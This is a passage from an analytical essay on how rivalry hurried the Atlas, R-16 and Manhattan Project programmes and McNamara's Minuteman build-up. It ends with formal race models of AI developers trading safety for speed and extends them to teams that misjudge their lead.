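The first Atlas lost thrust after about 24 seconds and looped through its own trail of fire before a safety officer destroyed it. Five of the first eight flights failed, although Spires notes that each produced useful data. Later test versions did better in 1958, but six of eight launches in the first half of 1959 missed most of their objectives, according to Cleary's *The 6555th*, an Air Force history of launches from Cape Canaveral. Those six included the first three flights of the Atlas D, the version meant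 for service, which all exploded within three minutes. The failures delayed the missile by 60 days. Meanwhile, builders had gone ahead with its launch sites, and they finished the first, at Vandenberg in California, months before tests had shown that the Atlas D worked.

Schriever faced a plainer choice between the schedule and a repair with the Thor, a shorter-range missile for bases in Britain. By the spring of 1958 its engineers had traced most of its failures to the turbopumps that fed the engine, and a better pump was on the way. Schriever could halt flights until the engines were modified, which Spires calls "the safer route", or keep flying with the faulty pumps. He kept flying because the Thor was due in service by early 1960. He also had an engineering reason, since a flight that failed late could still provide data on the guidance system and nose cone. Only six of the first 18 Thors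 succeeded completely. In September 1958 the Air Force judged the missile ready and delivered the first one to England.

On 1 September 1959 the Air Force accepted the Atlas D, which had succeeded in two of its five flights from Cape Canaveral. Eight days later a squadron at Vandenberg fired one that landed within a mile of its target in the Pacific, and on 31 October three missiles with nuclear warheads went on alert.

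The Air Force called the Atlas missile operational almost two years before it finished preparing crews to operate it by themselves. Convair, which made the missile, trained the crews and expected to hand over in September 1960. San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down* reports that the first five launches under the crews' own direction failed, and that investigators found the Atlas "nowhere near ready" for the Air Force to run unsupervised. On the night of 12 October, while Kennedy was campaigning on the missile gap, an Atlas on a training launch destroyed itself about a minute after leaving Vandenberg. People 18 miles away could see the explosion, according to The Press' *Atlas Missile Explodes* (1960). The Air Force then began Golden Ram, a nine-month programme to retrain crews and rewrite procedures. It ended in August 1961, after five successful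 launches in a row, the last two without Convair's help.

To save construction time, the Air Force kept the first Atlas squadrons in lightly built surface shelters. One radio station guided several missiles, so their launchers had to stand close together, where a single warhead could destroy them all. The station could handle only one launch every fifteen minutes. Later versions steered themselves and could be placed further apart, but crews still had to load liquid oxygen before firing and never met the fifteen-minute reaction time the Strategic Air Command wanted.

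In May 1964 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American ICBMs of all types had succeeded in "better than sixty percent" of their flights, but warned that this did not establish how reliable the whole force would be in war. The Atlas D force peaked at 32 missiles in 1962. If crews had managed to launch them all before an attack, about 19 would have flown properly at a success rate of sixty per cent. This estimate is rough because the rate covers other missiles too, but it shows how far the number of missiles on alert overstated the force's usable strength.

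### Rebuilt sites and exploding silos

Whenever a test led to a change in the missile, the Army's engineers had to change launch sites they were already building, often by ripping out finished work. By April 1962 they had issued 2,676 contract changes for the Atlas sites. These changes cost $96 million and raised the contract price by 40 per cent. More changes followed once the missiles were in service, under a modification programme called Red Heat.

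The last version, the Atlas F, was kept in an underground silo, already fuelled with kerosene. To fire it, the crew pumped in more than 18,000 gallons of liquid oxygen and raised the loaded missile to the surface on a lift. Liquid oxygen is at about minus 183 degrees Celsius, and a leak can turn a small spark into a fierce fire. Crews practised the loading with the warhead removed. The Strategic Air Command at first required ten exercises in a row for every missile, the last two of them successful. According to Simpson (2006), in *LOX and RP-1*, the command settled for two successes in a row after working out how long ten exercises would take for a force that size.

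Between June 1963 and May 1964, explosions during four exercises each destroyed a missile and its silo, three of them at Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico. Nobody was hurt. Simpson takes the details from Senate hearings held that summer. In the first accident, investigators suspected either contaminated oxygen or broken bolts in a filter. Nobody had checked the oxygen, because no rule required it. In the second, a commander investigating a leak switched off equipment labelled "nonessential", which included the cooling pumps for a diesel generator. The generator's engine overheated and ignited spilled fuel.

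The third silo had failed all seven of its earlier loading exercises. On the eighth, the lift stuck, and the crew kept a valve closed while pressure built up in the oxygen tank. When the valve opened by itself, the cold liquid oxygen broke the cables that held up the missile. The fourth accident happened at Altus, Oklahoma, just after the silo had received the Red Heat modifications. A misaligned pipe probably leaked oxygen, and the system meant to spray water on the fire did not work.

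Haste explains why so many Atlas F silos shared the same faults. The Air Force had built them at six bases before investigators found defects in the wiring and in a fuel drain, which a year or two of practice at one silo might have revealed. Fear of the Soviet Union does not explain the crew's errors in 1964, such as keeping a valve closed. Those were failures of judgement and training, and liquid oxygen would have been dangerous on any timetable.

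The Titan is a useful comparison because its timetable was less demanding than the Atlas's. Titans exploded too, and after one explosion in December 1959 the Air Force blamed weak management at Martin, the company that built the missile. Martin's president took charge himself, and the next flight succeeded. Of 47 Titan I test flights, 32 succeeded completely and only five failed outright. The comparison is imperfect because the Titan's engineers had learned from the Atlas, but the chance to learn from earlier work is also a benefit of waiting.

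The Air Force had been planning since early 1963 to retire both missiles. According to Spires, the silo explosions persuaded McNamara to retire them sooner. Almost all the Atlas squadrons came off alert between May 1964 and March 1965, when the last Atlas F silos had been in service for little more than two years.

### Did concurrency field a deterrent years earlier?

Major General Osmond Ritland, one of Schriever's senior officers, argued in about 1960 that the Air Force had chosen concurrency because it was the only way to meet the needs of national security in the time available, not because it was easy. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in its 1964 article, pointed out that the result was a first Atlas squadron operational in little more than five years, when von Neumann's committee had expected an ICBM to take six to eight.

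By that measure the programme gained between one and three years. Compared with the 1953 plan, it gained at least five, but that plan was slow partly because it was underfunded. From 1951 to 1954 the Atlas received $26.2 million, while each of two winged missiles that proved nearly useless received more than $220 million. The later programme had far more money, a lighter warhead and a commander who could overrule almost anyone. Bair accepts that overlapping the work would have achieved less without that priority and authority. The gain is also smaller if the Atlas is counted as a usable weapon from August 1961, when its crews could launch it reliably, rather than from 1959, when three missiles went on alert.

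The hurry was still partly justified. The Soviet Union had about 91 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1963. On the slow plan, the United States would have had no ICBMs by then, only bombers and submarines. A president in 1955 could not know how slowly the Soviet force would grow, and he had good reason to want an American ICBM before 1964.

That argument justifies starting early and building a few squadrons quickly, but it justifies building twelve less well. The first ten Minutemen, which used solid fuel and did not have to be fuelled before launch, went on alert on 27 October 1962. The Air Force took over its last Atlas sites eight weeks later. An Atlas silo cost $3.6 million, and a Minuteman silo cost $500,000. Planners in 1958 needed a fallback because the Minuteman was also being developed concurrently and they could not be sure it would work. The first few squadrons would probably have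 been enough, and the planners could have built the rest only if the Minuteman ran late.

The Atlas was a sound design. It flew 576 times, including its long later use for launching satellites and astronauts, and 477 of those flights (83 per cent) succeeded. But the Air Force deployed it during the years when it was least reliable.

### The R-16 explosion

Soviet engineers had a better reason to hurry, because they really were behind. In the autumn of 1960 the Soviet Union had only a few launchers for the SS-6, which took hours to prepare, while the United States had a large bomber force and was adding Atlas squadrons. The Soviet leadership wanted a missile it could deploy in numbers, and its best hope was the R-16, which burned a hydrazine fuel with nitric acid. Crews could store both liquids at ordinary temperatures, but the liquids are poisonous and corrosive, and they ignite on contact.

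Mikhail Yangel's design bureau developed the R-16. His rival Sergei Korolev, who had built the SS-6, distrusted Yangel's propellants and was developing a competing missile, the R-9, that used liquid oxygen. Yangel therefore had his own reason to fly first. The officials in charge also wanted a launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, came to Baikonur, the test range at Tyuratam, to supervise.

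Crews fuelled the first R-16 on 23 October. That evening an electrical fault burst the wrong set of membranes, the thin seals that kept propellant out of the engines, and a small leak appeared. With the seals broken, the corrosive propellant would soon damage the engine, so the crews had to either launch within a day or two or drain the missile and take it away for repair. Draining it would probably have meant missing the anniversary. Nedelin's commission chose to repair it on the pad with its tanks full.

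On 24 October, engineers and soldiers worked on platforms around the missile, with many more people close by than the job required. Nedelin sat on a chair a short distance away, which made it hard for anyone else to insist on leaving. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a device that controlled the sequence of events in flight. Because the missile's batteries were already connected and one of the safeguards against early ignition was no longer in place, the device signalled the second-stage engine to fire. The engine's flame burned through the tank below.

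Nedelin and many of the R-16's leading engineers died. Yangel survived because he had gone to a shelter to smoke. The official inquiry at first counted 74 dead. Later counts, which include people who died in hospital, mostly range from 78 to 126, and some Western accounts in the 1960s put the toll at about 300. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989.

The Soviet Union wanted the R-16 soon because the United States was ahead, but the deadline of 7 November was set for domestic reasons, and the contest with Korolev added to the pressure. A launch two weeks later would have left the military balance unchanged. The original faults arose in a new electrical system that nobody had tried on a complete, fuelled missile. People died because managers let a crowd work around the missile, and Nedelin could have cleared the pad without delaying the launch. The haste saved no time,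 as the next R-16 took off about three months later, in February 1961, and the first units went on duty that November.

### The check on igniting the atmosphere

Fear of a rival hurried the Manhattan Project, but its physicists still investigated the worst accident they could imagine. In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb would work. Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in a similar way.

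Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who only weeks earlier had warned Bush that Germany might drop bombs in 1943. Compton firmly believed in the German threat, but he still thought the calculation had to come first. He wrote in his memoirs that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Here *H*, the expected loss from going ahead without checking, is the chance of ignition multiplied by the loss of everyone. Unless that chance was minute, *H* would be larger than *p* × *D* however close the Germans were.

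Ignition depended on whether a burning region would gain energy faster than it lost it. Fusion adds energy, but hot gas radiates it away, and the losses grow as the gas gets hotter. Hans Bethe went through Teller's figures within days and found that they rested on unjustified assumptions. With realistic losses, the reaction would die out. The United States had exploded five atomic bombs by the time Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a Los Alamos report on the problem, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. However, they called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

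This check was much easier to keep than the Atlas flight tests. It needed only a few theorists, and the project did not yet have the plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb, so it delayed nothing. The people in charge of the schedule also understood the danger and faced it like everyone else. Because the result was reassuring, nobody learned whether the project would have stopped for a worrying one. An interviewer reported in 1959 that Compton had set a limit of about three chances in a million, but Bethe rejected the idea that anyone had calculated such a probability.

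Weapons designers checked their own work in secret, and even skilled physicists could miss a nuclear reaction. In March 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to release about six megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in its fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, the lithium-7 produced large amounts of extra tritium, and the bomb released fifteen megatons. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

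## What happened to the pace once the rival proved weak

When the Alsos mission found in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb, the Americans were still almost eight months from testing theirs. If fear of Germany had been setting their pace, they could have slowed down then, but they did not. In 1961 the American government learned that the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, did not exist, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

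### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. He had joined the work because he wanted a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, describes his doubts, which built up for most of 1944. At dinner with the Chadwicks in March, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. The remark shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. Niels Bohr talked to him about a coming nuclear arms race between East and West.

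Rotblat also noticed how long the bomb was taking, and reasoned that if the Americans needed so much time, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. Like Compton, who had taken American progress as a sign of German progress, he assumed that the two sides were alike. But by 1944 the size of the American plants gave him a much better idea of what a bomb required.

According to the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat stayed on because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. The news that they had given up removed that worry. In emails that The New York Review of Books described after his death, he said he decided to leave because of this news, not Groves's remark.

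When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the conversations it described, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat had to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, apparently the only scientist to leave because Germany had no bomb.

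The ban kept Rotblat from putting his argument to colleagues who had joined for the same reason, but he learned from earlier and later conversations why they stayed. Most often, they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling this forty years later, but it does explain why so few people left, even though many had come because of Germany.

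### The schedule after Strasbourg

On 30 December 1944 Groves told General Marshall that the first uranium bomb should be ready by about 1 August 1945. Germany, the rival the project was supposed to be racing, surrendered on 8 May. The work stayed on schedule, and the bomb was ready at its Pacific base by the end of July.

Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security hearing that he did not think the laboratory ever worked harder to speed things up than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb. Groves testified at the same hearing that the urgency had been there from the start and did not increase towards the end. Stimson had told him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day if he could. Anyone on the project who thought something would delay it by a day had a duty to telephone Groves directly.

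Groves and Oppenheimer could both have been right. Groves was describing his orders, which never changed, and Oppenheimer was describing the work at Los Alamos. Plutonium and enriched uranium arrived there in quantity only in 1945, so the laboratory would have been busiest then whatever was happening in Germany. Oppenheimer's testimony is therefore good evidence that the project did not slow down, but weak evidence that the German surrender sped it up.

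### Trinity and the Potsdam conference

The plutonium bomb needed a test because its explosives had to crush a ball of metal evenly from all sides, which nobody had done with a real bomb. The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, the day before Truman, Churchill and Stalin opened their conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin.

By the usual account, Truman put off the conference until July partly so that he would know whether the bomb worked. Stimson wrote in his diary in May that it would be terrible to gamble for such high stakes without this "master card". Oppenheimer recalled in 1954 that he had been under "incredible pressure" to carry out the test before the leaders met.

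The project's meteorologist had preferred dates a few days later. Thunderstorms crossed the site during the night, and rain could have washed radioactive dust onto people living nearby. Groves and Oppenheimer waited an hour and a half for the weather to improve, then went ahead. They accepted a greater risk to keep a date that suited Truman's negotiations with Stalin, and no foreign bomb project influenced that decision. But the negotiations can explain only the choice of a day in July, not why the project had kept up its pace all winter.

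### From Germany to Japan and the Soviet Union

The project's leaders had begun to think about using the bomb against Japan long before they knew that Germany had none. On 5 May 1943 the committee that supervised the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. Its members preferred a Japanese target partly because they respected German physicists and thought the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

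On 24 June, Bush told Roosevelt that "our point of view or our emphasis on the program would shift" if they intended to use the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. He saw that deterring a German bomb was a different purpose from attacking a country that had no bomb. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against the Japanese. By the time the Alsos team reached Strasbourg, the project already had a purpose that did not depend on a German rival.

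Japan replaced Germany as the target, but American leaders did not seriously expect it to build a bomb. A project that only needs to beat a rival has little reason to hurry once it is safely ahead, but one meant to end a war gains from every day it saves. Groves told the television producer Freed (1963) in a filmed interview that the United States had been losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific. At that rate, a month's delay would have meant losing about 7,500 men. Groves was defending the use of the bomb, and finishing it a month sooner might not have ended the war a month sooner. Still, his argument did not depend on an estimate of anyone else's progress.

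Groves's statements about the Soviet Union do not all mean the same thing. In 1954 he testified that within about two weeks of taking charge, in September 1942, he had no doubt that Russia was an enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis. When Freed asked about this, Groves corrected him to "a future enemy" and talked only about secrecy. He said he had wanted to keep the work from Russia and every other nation because the American people had paid for it. He described his mission as ending the war sooner. At the Chadwicks' dinner, if Rotblat remembered the remark correctly, Groves went much further and gave the Soviet Union as the reason for the bomb.

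Even in Rotblat's account, Groves was not racing against a Soviet bomb. He thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. But the Soviet Union did give some leaders a reason to hurry in the last weeks of the war. Stalin had promised to join the war against Japan about three months after Germany's defeat, and they wanted Japan to surrender before his armies advanced far into Asia.

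Some of the scientists had worked on the bomb because of Germany. Groves told Freed that, apart from two men with religious scruples, nobody objected to using it until after Germany surrendered. He said the later objectors were mostly in Chicago and had been bitterly anti-German. He meant this as a criticism, but people who had feared a German bomb would naturally ask new questions once the danger had passed. He also said the Chicago group had time to debate because its main work was done. By the time its members argued about how to use the bomb, they could do little to slow its construction.

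### How McNamara arrived at 1,000 Minutemen

In the missile case, the Soviet Union remained the enemy, and Kennedy had begun expanding the American force before the agencies corrected their estimates. On 30 January 1961, ten days after taking office, he ordered the Navy to speed up Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater. Shapley (2013), in *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara, reports a second acceleration on 28 March, to 29 submarines carrying 464 missiles, up from the 19 submarines Eisenhower had planned. McNamara already knew by then that the missile gap was false, so the March increase cannot have rested on a belief that the United States was behind. Kennedy justified it mainly by the need for weapons that could survive a surprise attack. That was a sound reason to prefer submarines to bombers on open airfields, but it did not determine how many to build.

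A few days after the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, the White House received *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, a secret paper on the forces needed up to 1967. In it, McNamara still credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50. He called its build-up "deliberately paced, not a crash program" and expected 200 to 400 Soviet missiles by mid-1964. He nevertheless recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967, with 900 in underground silos and 100 on trains, where they would be harder to find.

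The Air Force and Navy wanted more of nearly everything.

| Planned for mid-1967 | McNamara | Air Force or Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutemen in silos | 900 | 2,300 |
| Minutemen on trains | 100 | 300 |
| Titan missiles | 114 | 132 |
| Polaris missiles | 656 | 720 |
| B-52 bombers | 630 | 675 |
| KC-135 tanker aircraft | 640 | 800 |

For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 more Minutemen in silos. The Army and Navy chiefs wanted at most 100, and McNamara chose 100. He calculated that the services' larger plans would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy few extra targets. In his middle case for 1967, in which the Soviet Union attacked first, either force would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger force would destroy 25 per cent of the Soviet missiles in silos, compared with 7 per cent for the smaller one.

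Those silos were the weakest part of McNamara's calculation. He allowed for 400 to 1,100 of them in 1967, although he had no evidence that the Soviet Union was building any. He thought it would be logical for Soviet leaders to protect their next missiles this way, and they did later build many silos. A planner who must aim at every silo the Soviet Union might build will still want a big force after learning that it has very few missiles now. The new estimate had corrected the current count and the forecast for the next two years, while McNamara was planning six years ahead.

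McNamara also described a way to wait for better evidence. He was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, which would let the Air Force add missiles in silos about 26 months after ordering them. He was confident that if the Soviet Union exceeded even his most pessimistic estimate, the United States would find out in time to respond. He could therefore have ordered a smaller force and enlarged it only if Soviet construction required it. He used this reasoning to argue against the Air Force's plan, but still asked for 1,000 missiles.

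Politics probably explains some of the difference. According to a widely repeated account, Kennedy's advisers thought about 450 Minutemen would do and asked McNamara why he wanted 950. He answered that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without "getting murdered". Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and could not easily cut the missile programme after winning. The Air Force kept pressing too, and Shapley notes that its requests for the 1964 budget again included more Minutemen.

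By late 1963 the planned Minuteman force had risen to 1,200 missiles. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* estimated that, if weapons performed as expected, an American attack in 1969 would kill 158 million Soviet people with 950 Minutemen and 165 million with 1,400. Other American weapons would kill 115 million without any Minutemen. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, whose job was to look for savings, thought that a slower build-up "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public" if Johnson strongly supported it, which suggests that public opinion had been holding the numbers up. A year later McNamara fixed the force at 1,000, all in silos, and kept it there.

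### What McNamara cut

After Sputnik the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Bird and Bird credit the corrected estimate with giving the government its first basis in more than seven years for sorting them out, which it did in 1962 and 1963. But several of the best-known cuts had other causes.

In March 1961, half a year before the new estimate, Kennedy cut the B-70, a planned supersonic bomber, to a few prototypes. He also cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft and dropped two squadrons of Titan missiles. In September McNamara refused to buy the extra B-52s the Air Force wanted because missiles were cheaper and safer from attack. One wing of the bombers, with their tankers and missiles, cost as much as 250 Minuteman missiles. He refused more Titans because each cost as much as four Minutemen. His reasons for both refusals would have held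 even if the Soviet Union had had hundreds of missiles.

In September 1961, when McNamara already knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, he still planned to buy 1,150 Skybolts, missiles that bombers would launch in flight. He moved to cancel Skybolt in November 1962, after it had failed its tests while Polaris and Minuteman were succeeding, according to *Robert McNamara as Secretary of Defense*.

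The lower estimate was probably the main reason McNamara cancelled the Minuteman trains that December. He had described them as insurance against several dangers, the first being that the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States, and had said he would reconsider if those dangers did not appear. Money also mattered, because the Air Force's version would have cost two and a half times as much per missile as Minutemen in silos.

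### Why the pace held

Fear of Germany was a main reason the United States began the atomic bomb project. After December 1941 the country was also at war, which makes the two motives hard to separate until the German threat disappeared in late 1944. The project kept its pace then and after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and slowed only after Japan surrendered in August. Within weeks Groves had closed one uranium plant and part of another, and scientists were leaving Los Alamos for their universities. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine bombs. A better uranium plant had made the closed facilities less necessary, but the government was also clearly no longer rushing.

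This timing also suggests that the Soviet Union did not simply replace Germany as the reason to hurry. Groves distrusted the Soviet Union as much in 1946 as in 1944, yet the project did not keep its wartime speed. He believed this enemy was many years behind. The war with Japan fits the timing much better, and it was reason enough to keep hurrying even without a rival's progress. The Potsdam conference added pressure in the final weeks.

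There was no war for the missile programme to help end, and Washington did not find another adversary to justify it. In his draft, McNamara considered a country whose name censors have deleted, probably China. He did not expect it to have a significant long-range nuclear force in that period, and said the United States would have time to respond if it built one.

In his 1967 speech on deterrence, McNamara blamed fear of what the Soviet Union might build, saying that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. This is partly convincing, since he did plan against silos that did not yet exist. But in 1961 he had written that he would see a larger Soviet build-up in time to match it, so uncertainty alone did not oblige him to order 1,000 missiles. The story about Congress and Gordon's advice to Johnson both suggest that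 domestic politics accounted for much of the excess. Politics did not decide everything, though, since McNamara was able to refuse the Air Force's request for 1,600 Minutemen.

Earlier commitments also limited how quickly McNamara could change course. He asked for $8.9 billion for long-range nuclear forces in the 1963 budget, but about $6.9 billion of that was for things the government had decided on in earlier years. His plan raised the number of Minutemen in silos from 150 to 600 in the year to mid-1964, then added only 100 a year. The lower estimate came too late to change the steepest part of the build-up much, because the government had already paid to start the silos and factories it depended on.

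## What race models and an experiment show about perceived leads

In 1961 McNamara planned against Soviet silos that did not yet exist, and the Soviet Union later built many of them. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, described a spiral model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Each state arms because it is afraid, and the other takes the new weapons as proof of hostile plans. According to a summary on adambrown.info, the two sides could settle their differences, but they exaggerate each other's hostility and rely on threats instead of conciliation. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, counts any self-reinforcing conflict as a spiral. One type begins when a state protects itself in ways it knows will also endanger others.

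The deterrence model, which Jervis set against the spiral model, starts with the opposite mistake, in which an aggressor decides that the states defending the existing order are too weak or too timid to stop it. The great danger for those states is therefore looking weak, as Domsalla explains in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*. The usual example is Hitler, and Jervis (1988) recalls in *War and Misperception* that Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. A government facing such an enemy does better to show its strength, because conciliation may cause the war it is meant to prevent.

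A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that in both models, states cause wars by adopting policies they wrongly expect will make a rival comply. Jervis thinks both kinds of mistake have led to wars, and that historians still cannot be sure whether Britain judged German intentions correctly before 1914. Both models are mostly about a rival's hostility, but the leaders of a weapons project also have to judge the rival's progress. Researchers have studied that second question with several formal models that treat hostility as a fixed number.

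### A race between two teams

The best known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams, which could be companies or state projects, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner at 0.75 has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

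Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing, so the team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by *L* and chooses a safety of *s*. The second team can stay behind, in which case the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team gets an average value of (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which gives it an average value of almost *s* − *L*. It gains by overtaking only if

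*s* − *L* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *L* / *e*.

The leader can therefore keep its safety at *L* / *e* and still win, but a more cautious leader would lose the race. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the result is

*s* = *L* / *e*, capped at 1.

The leading team takes more precautions when its lead is larger and fewer when enmity between the teams is greater. If neither team is ahead and enmity is above zero, the winner takes no precautions. The teams could reach this point gradually, each cutting a few precautions in response to the other's last cut.

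### What a mistaken lead does

In the model, a team may lack information about a capability, but it never holds a false belief about one. The example below extends the model by letting the leader misjudge its lead. Enmity is 0.8 and the true lead is 0.6. The second team knows the true lead, sees how much safety the leader has chosen, and overtakes if it would gain from doing so.

| Perceived lead | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Average value to the leader |
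|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | Leader | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.75 | Leader | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | Second team | 79% | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1 | Second team | 60% | 0.08 |

A leader that knows its true lead chooses a safety level of 0.75 and faces a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If it believes its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. It gains nothing from the extra risk, because the second team could not have caught up even by abandoning all safety. For every 0.1 that this leader underestimates its lead, the chance of disaster rises by 12.5 percentage points.

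Overestimating the lead is also dangerous, because it lets the second team win by cutting safety. A leading team that believes it is 0.8 ahead takes every precaution, so the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. A slight overestimate is more dangerous than a large one, because the second team has to cut much more safety to win.

The last column of the table helps explain why governments prefer worst-case estimates. A leader that greatly underestimates its lead still gets an average value of 0.25, while one that overestimates it even slightly gets almost nothing. Garthoff's estimators, who regarded overestimating the enemy as mere over-insurance, were right that the two errors are not equally harmful. But in this example, greatly underestimating the lead still loses the leader two-thirds of the value it could have had.

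### When information raises the danger

Correct information makes this leader safer, yet Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally makes races more dangerous. They reach that conclusion by averaging over every pair of capabilities the teams might have, with each capability equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. If the maximum is 1 and enmity is 0.8, their formulas for two teams give these results:

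| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | 37.5% |
| Only its own capability | 63% |
| Both capabilities | 59% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by the same amount, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its success less likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e* equals one half, which gives a safety of 0.625.

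With full information, the leader chooses more safety than this only if its lead is above 0.5. Two capabilities picked at random are that far apart only a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters, the leader learns that its rival is fairly close and cuts its safety. The example's true lead of 0.6 falls in the less common group, where learning the true lead reassures the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare informed teams with teams that know they are ignorant, not with teams that hold false beliefs. A team that knows it is ignorant keeps its safety at 0.625, while a false alarm makes the leader in the example drop to 0.25. Correcting a false alarm makes the race safer, but correcting false confidence can make it more dangerous. If the true lead is 0.2 and the leader believes it is 0.6, the second team overtakes with a safety of just under 0.55, and the chance of disaster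 is about 45 per cent. If the leader learns the truth, it cuts its safety to 0.25 and the chance rises to 75 per cent.

According to the paper's summary, danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but its formulas do not always support this. In the table above, each team is slightly safer when it knows its rival's capability as well as its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes the largest risks when it is weak, and it can then win only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities vary widely, both teams are unlikely to be weak, so teams are safer knowing only their own capabilities.

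Adding teams usually increases the danger. When teams have no information, going from two teams to five lowers safety from 0.625 to 0.25. Merging a country's companies into one project would reduce the number of teams and might widen the country's lead, but in the model two teams are enough for a race.

### When the stronger project can still lose

The rule that safety equals the lead divided by enmity depends on the highest score always winning. In real research, a weaker team may get lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the other parts of the model but turn victory into a probability. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by *g* wins with probability

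1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *g*)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When it is zero, the score makes no difference and each side has an equal chance of winning. When it is very large, the higher score almost always wins and the model reproduces the result of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. For two equally capable states that know they are level, the equations give a safety of 2 / (*m* × *e*), capped at 1, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race and *e* is enmity. With enmity at 0.8, safety is 0.25 if *m* is 10, 0.5 if *m* is 5, and complete if *m* is 2.5 or less. Believing that a rival has caught up therefore does the most harm when leaders also believe that a small advantage will decide the race.

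Decisiveness also changes how much a mistaken belief about the lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat an *m* of 5 as moderate. With that value in the earlier example, a leader who knows that its lead is 0.6 chooses a safety of about 0.84, and the chance of disaster is about 27 per cent. If it mistakenly believes the lead is 0.2, it chooses about 0.58, and the chance rises to about 45 per cent. This increase is serious, but much smaller than the jump from 25 to 75 per cent in the fully decisive race. This calculation also extends the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who do not let states hold false beliefs either.

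Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects in the model. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. For the simulated values, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below about 6, so it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Above that, it is safer for each to know only its own.

They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a project, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the range was much narrower. American scientists grew more alarmed about Germany once they believed a bomb would work. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that extra effort then seemed likely to decide who won.

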